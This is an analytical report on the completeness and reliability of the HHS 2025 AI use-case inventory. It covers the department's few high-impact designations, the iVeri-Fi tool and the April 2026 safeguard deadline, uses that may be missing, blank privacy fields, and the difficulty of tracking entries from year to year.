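HHS has a reasonable case for listing so few high-impact uses. Extracting data is different from deciding what to do with it, and OMB's memorandum expressly allows for AI that supports a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it. Much of the inventory is also research management or office work. A chatbot like ChatCDC isn't normally used to make decisions about members of the public. The high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. HHS provides much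 less care itself, so a lower share of high-impact uses is to be expected.

Anex-Ries told FedScoop that a large rise in total uses with no rise in high-impact ones should prompt immediate questions. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because the new entries could be mostly chatbots and early plans. His stronger objection is that HHS, like Homeland Security, appears to be using the words "a principal basis" to get around the safeguards, with justifications "only two sentences long". The family separation tool's entry supports this objection, since HHS changed the tool's label but not the description of its function. The notices of concern are more ambiguous because their description changed as well.

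Wirtschafter, of Brookings, expected HHS to report more high-impact uses because OMB's definition includes human health and safety. She said HHS has "a category in high-impact built for them". The inventory has dozens of health and medical entries, but neither of the two high-impact uses is for diagnosing or treating people.

Some of HHS's work does fall within OMB's medical categories. The department treats patients at the NIH Clinical Center, a research hospital, and through the Indian Health Service, which provides care to American Indians and Alaska Natives. Neither has a high-impact entry, though NIH's 2025 uses include clinical assistance. Not classifying these tools as high-impact could be correct if they only draft notes or find records, or if they are research that doesn't yet affect care. It would be much harder to justify for a tool that marks suspicious areas on a patient's scan,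 because a doctor may well rely on the marks.

CMS's work against fraud raises a similar problem. OMB's list includes detecting the fraudulent use of government services, and CMS uses AI to look for unusual billing patterns. CMS could argue that investigators use a flag only to decide where to look, and that any penalty is based on what they find. This is a good argument if CMS takes no action until someone has examined the claims, but it is weaker if a flag is enough to hold up a payment or is the main reason for opening an investigation.

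Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that agencies don't publish their full analyses or explain how they use the exceptions, so outsiders can't check the labels. HHS did not respond to several requests from FedScoop, including detailed questions about how it decides which uses are high-impact. The best reading without HHS's risk analyses is that the department should have far fewer high-impact uses than Veterans Affairs, but probably more than two.

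### iVeri-Fi and the April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. HHS promised in its compliance plan to meet the deadline. Going by its inventory, HHS had little to do, because neither of the two uses it listed as high-impact was deployed.

The iVeri-Fi entry casts doubt on this. CMS listed the tool as pre-deployment, but also reported that a contractor, Secro, began using it in 2024 and that the tool is already part of CMS's Eligibility Workers Support System. CMS may be testing a new version, may regard the contractor's use as separate from its own, or may have chosen the wrong stage. The contractor's involvement wouldn't exempt the tool, because M-25-21 covers AI used on an agency's behalf. If iVeri-Fi is fully deployed, CMS should have answered the questions about safeguards and met the April deadline.

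According to the entry, iVeri-Fi will "make the adjudication decision" using rules for remote identity proofing. CMS didn't specify the decision, but it is probably whether a person has proved who they are. CMS says that remote identity proofing for its own login system relies on the credit reporting company Experian, which uses a person's credit history to confirm their identity. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Remote Identity Proofing* warns that such checks can keep eligible people from getting benefits, and that immigrants and victims of identity theft are among those most affected. Anyone iVeri-Fi wrongly rejected would need a way to appeal, but the entry doesn't show whether CMS provides one.

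For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done about the deadline. HHS was among the departments that had neither replied nor posted an updated inventory, along with Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce and Transportation. Veterans Affairs had completed the safeguard questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Energy had relabeled two Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them.

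HHS's inventory page still has a review date of January 29, 2026. It lists no later version of the 2025 inventory and no separate summary of the 13 presumptions that HHS overruled, although M-25-21 required agencies to publish such summaries by the April deadline. HHS may consider the brief reasons in the inventory sufficient.

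## How complete and reliable is the inventory?

HHS's AI inventory has omitted some uses, left questions about others unanswered, and given readers no way to match some entries with the previous year's. The last two problems are visible in the published files. Omissions are harder to find because outsiders first have to learn about a tool from another source.

### GAO's 2023 audit

The only detailed outside audit of HHS's reporting, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is now old. It compared agencies' fiscal year 2022 inventories with the instructions for compiling them. Of the 23 agencies reviewed, 20 had filed an inventory, and 15 of those 20, including HHS, had incomplete or inaccurate data.

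HHS was among 13 agencies that left out required details. These could be the stage of development, the responsible office, a contact or whether the public could see the entry, but GAO didn't specify which ones HHS missed. HHS also gave some uses a stage of development that wasn't among the permitted choices, and listed research projects that the rules excluded. Agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions, among other things.

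HHS sent OMB 87 uses, but GAO could count only 52 as public, close to the 50 that HHS posted. HHS had marked some of the other 35 as not for release and left the rest unmarked. There is no such comparison for 2025, because OMB's instructions don't generally require an agency to publish how many uses it withholds.

GAO recommended that HHS add the missing information to the inventory and make the data follow the instructions. It also recommended that HHS plan how to bring each AI application into line with the principles in the 2020 executive order, or retire it. HHS agreed with both recommendations, but they were still open in September 2025, according to GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025). HHS published its 2025 inventory four months later, so it may have since made progress on the first recommendation.

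### Known deployments that may be missing

One way to look for omissions is to check whether the 2025 files include AI that HHS is known to use.

| Deployment | Who runs the AI | In HHS's 2025 files? | Exempt under OMB's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the Grok chatbot on RealFood.gov | xAI | No | Debatable |
| Elsa, FDA's staff assistant | FDA | Unconfirmed | No |
| FDA's agentic platform | FDA | Unconfirmed | No, except perhaps for routine tasks |
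| WISeR, a Medicare prior authorization program | Contractors for CMS | Unconfirmed, but not as high-impact | No |
| ChatGPT for all staff | OpenAI | Yes, for at least one specific use | Routine tasks don't need their own entries |

The Grok link is the only confirmed omission. Elsa, the agentic platform and WISeR can't be counted as missing, because neither FedScoop's account of the 2025 inventory nor coverage of the Bipartisan Policy Center's analysis shows whether each has an entry.

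RealFood.gov, which promotes the department's dietary guidance, encourages visitors to use AI to answer their health questions and sends them to xAI's chatbot, Grok. This seems to fit OMB's definition of a use case, which includes AI used to "provide the public with a particular benefit", because HHS chose the chatbot and directed people to it. HHS could argue that it only links to another organization's product. The "xAI gov" listings in the commercial file cover drafting and social media, and none of that file's 20 tasks is answering the public's health questions. The website was new when HHS released the inventory, which may partly explain the omission.

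FDA launched Elsa in June 2025 for all its employees, including scientific reviewers and investigators. FDA credited its "in-house experts" with the rollout in an announcement that kcompliance reposted on a blog as *FDA Launches Elsa, a Generative AI Tool to Boost Employee Efficiency* (2025). The inventory's commercial file is for off-the-shelf products, so a tool built for FDA should have its own entry, even if staff mostly use it to summarize documents.

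The agentic platform launched later, on December 1, 2025, three weeks before inventories were due at OMB. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes it as an optional system for complex tasks, such as managing meeting schedules, helping with reviews of new products and automating parts of inspections. The late launch wouldn't justify leaving it out, because agencies must also list uses still in development. But a platform isn't a use case under OMB's definition. FDA could reasonably have listed product reviews and inspections as separate entries without naming the platform in either, so a search for its name might find nothing.

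WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help review whether Medicare should cover certain procedures before patients receive them. As with iVeri-Fi, using contractors doesn't exempt CMS from reporting the use. The program is also close to a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, allocating care in public insurance. CMS's only high-impact entry is iVeri-Fi, so CMS either left WISeR out or decided that it wasn't high-impact. CMS could defend the second choice if clinicians, not the software, decide in practice whether to refuse coverage.

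HHS staff use chatbots every day, but the inventory doesn't show how many people use them. ChatGPT appears in the main inventory when a division reports a specific use, like the civil rights office's pilot. For ordinary drafting or summarizing, the commercial file needs only one line per task for the whole department. That line would be the same whether ten employees used the product once a month or tens of thousands used it every day, and neither of the 2025 forms has a field for the number of users. CDC was the first federal agency to give all its staff an internal generative AI chatbot, according to coverage of the Bipartisan Policy Center's analysis. That chatbot has its own entries, but they don't show how many employees started using it.

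The commercial file can also overstate year-to-year change. Das and colleagues found that 87% of agencies reported using commercial AI to summarize long reports in 2025, up from 39% in 2024. They attribute part of the rise to the new format, which let an agency answer once for everyone instead of entering each use.

According to Brookings, the inventories also don't account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that the Trump administration launched in early 2025. If DOGE staff used their own AI tools to review HHS's contracts or grants, for instance, those tools would not be in the count of 447.

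### Missing answers

The most striking blanks concern privacy. By law, agencies must conduct and publish a privacy impact assessment for technology that collects personally identifiable information. On its 2025 form, OMB asks agencies for a link to the assessment. FedScoop reported that HHS indicated where to find the assessment for only one entry in its inventory. For the others, HHS gave no link or wrote that the assessment was forthcoming or not publicly available.

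Many of those entries wouldn't need an assessment, because they involve no personal information. Das and colleagues found that agencies across the government reported holding personal information for 22.8% of the 2025 entries where they had to answer that question. An answer was mandatory only for pilots and deployed uses, of which HHS had about 255. As a rough estimate, nearly 60 of these would involve personal information at the government-wide rate. The real number could well be higher, because so much of HHS's work concerns patients, people applying for benefits, and children.

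Venzke, of the American Civil Liberties Union, said that a privacy assessment the public can't see "defies the entire point" of having one. He said the links matter because an assessment may cover several systems or use a different name from the inventory, so people often can't find it by searching.

A missing link doesn't prove that HHS skipped the assessment, since staff may not have looked it up. But HHS has had gaps in the assessments themselves. GAO's 2025 letter includes an open recommendation that CDC conduct assessments for all its pandemic preparedness and response systems that hold personal information, and another that the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response update one of its assessments. Neither recommendation is specifically about AI, but they make it harder to assume that a finished assessment exists wherever a link is missing.

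Venzke complained more broadly that agencies left "many, many fields" blank or marked them as sensitive. It is difficult to judge how serious this is by counting empty cells, because a cell can be empty if the question didn't apply, the agency is still working on the answer, or someone ignored it. Das and colleagues had to work through OMB's instructions to determine which questions agencies were required to answer for each entry and which they could skip.

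Agencies can fill in more fields without giving more information. Across the government, the share of entries that left the question on demographic variables blank fell from 58% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, but the number that named a variable, such as age or sex, also fell, from 65 to 36. Many agencies gave a general assurance instead.

The rules can also make an inventory look more complete than it is. Brookings found that more than 85% of the government's deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. HHS has no such gaps, but only because it lists neither of its high-impact uses as deployed.

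### Following a use from year to year

HHS's public 2025 file omits the unique identifiers that each use case had in 2024, such as HHS-CDC-00050 for TowerScout. Without them, readers can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar title refers to a new tool or an old one that has been renamed.

HHS was within the rules, because OMB allows agencies to remove the identifier column before publication. But the form agencies send to OMB includes the column, and OMB forbids them to reuse a retired use case's identifier. HHS therefore probably has the identifiers already and could publish them with almost no effort. Das and colleagues counted 704 entries without an identifier in OMB's consolidated file for 2025, and HHS's 447 probably account for most of them.

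The entries on notices of concern about released children show why this matters. ACF listed a triage tool in 2024 and a data extraction tool with a different title in 2025, and readers have to guess whether they are the same tool. If both entries had the same code, readers would know that ACF had changed the tool or its description, and if the codes were different, they would know to ask what had happened to the triage tool.

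Das and colleagues tried to match entries across years for the whole government. They first paired entries from the same agency whose titles matched exactly or nearly. For the rest, a program scored each possible pair on the similarity of the titles, descriptions and offices, with titles counting for 72% of the score, and chose the best set of one-to-one matches. One of the researchers then reviewed the most likely pairs by hand. For 2024 and 2025, this produced 1,332 matches, of which 1,162 came from titles, 170 from the manual review and none from an identifier. They could follow only 150 uses through all three years.

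The reviewer marked only one pair in the study "uncertain", and it came from HHS. NIH listed an "NIH Grants Virtual Assistant" in 2023 and an "NBS Virtual Assistant" in 2024, and the published descriptions weren't enough to tell whether they were the same chatbot.

The matches let the researchers check how agencies explained changes in risk labels. Of 272 uses labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 16 moved to the presumed but not high-impact category, for which agencies must give a written reason. Another 28 moved directly to not high-impact, which requires no reason, and agencies gave none for 18 of them. HRSA's scholarship essay and site application tools moved directly to not high-impact, so OMB's rules did not require HRSA to explain the changes.

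Written reasons were often little better. Agencies gave 109 justifications for overruling the presumption in 2025 but used only 69 different texts, and the Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries. ACF's reason for its notices tool is short, but it at least describes the tool.

Answers also appeared and disappeared between years even when the questions stayed the same. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, described the patient data behind one of its risk scores in detail in 2024 but left the same fields blank in 2025. Das and colleagues call this "palimpsestic accountability", after palimpsests, manuscripts that scribes scraped clean and wrote over. Most of these changes came from two departments.

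| Question, for matched uses | Answers gained in 2025 | From Justice | Answers lost in 2025 | From Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security approval | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |
| Personal information | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Description of the data | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |

The study has no separate figures for HHS, but these numbers limit how large the changes there could have been. On personal information, for instance, all the other agencies together gained at most two answers and lost at most 14. So among the uses that the researchers could match, HHS can't have had changes as large as those at Justice or Veterans Affairs on these questions.

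The matching could miss a tool that an agency renamed and redescribed, which is where a reader most needs help. An unmatched entry may therefore not be new, and an agency may still use a tool whose entry disappeared. The researchers closely read only the entries with the most serious risk labels, but nearly all of HHS's entries are labeled not high-impact. They also studied only what agencies wrote and didn't examine what the agencies did.

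### The case for HHS's inventory

HHS discloses a good deal compared with other agencies. Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow, told FedScoop that its 2025 inventory was among the more detailed in describing each use and the problem it was meant to solve. HHS kept the column for privacy assessments, which some agencies dropped. It also still posts its inventories back to 2022 on a single page, so readers can try to compare them.

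Much of the criticism of HHS's AI also depends on what the department chose to publish. FedScoop drew on the inventory for its reports on the relabeled child welfare tools, the pilots meant to make up for missing staff, and Palantir's tools for finding grants that conflict with the diversity orders. HHS could have attracted less attention by describing the civil rights office's problem as "slow correspondence" instead of "staffing shortages". A vaguer inventory would probably have brought HHS less criticism, which is a reason not to judge the inventory's quality by the number of complaints.

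### Proposals for better inventories

Both Brookings and Das and colleagues want every use to have a consistent public identifier. For HHS this is the easiest improvement and probably the most valuable, since it would let readers separate new tools from renamed ones without any matching software. Das and colleagues would also have agencies:

- explain every move into or out of a high-risk category, including the evidence and whether the tool itself changed
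- distinguish an unanswered question from one that doesn't apply, is awaiting an update or has an answer the law protects
- keep old answers visible when new ones replace them
- describe when people review the AI's output, and whether they have the training, time and authority to reject it.

The rule on explanations would have required HRSA to say why it relabeled the scholarship tool. Separating the kinds of blank entries would show which HHS uses need a privacy assessment but don't have a public one. Brookings suggests that agencies also publish a short yearly account of how their use of AI has changed, which could cover things a spreadsheet doesn't, such as how many employees use ChatGPT.

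These proposals would mostly improve the entries that agencies already publish. Finding unreported uses requires checks inside the department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 audit of the Internal Revenue Service, offers a model. GAO recommended that the IRS set up a thorough quality check for inventory entries and give its staff clearer instructions so that every use gets reported. The IRS agreed. HHS's plan for standard collection procedures could serve the same purpose if it included a way to search for unreported tools, such as comparing the inventory with software contracts and security approvals.
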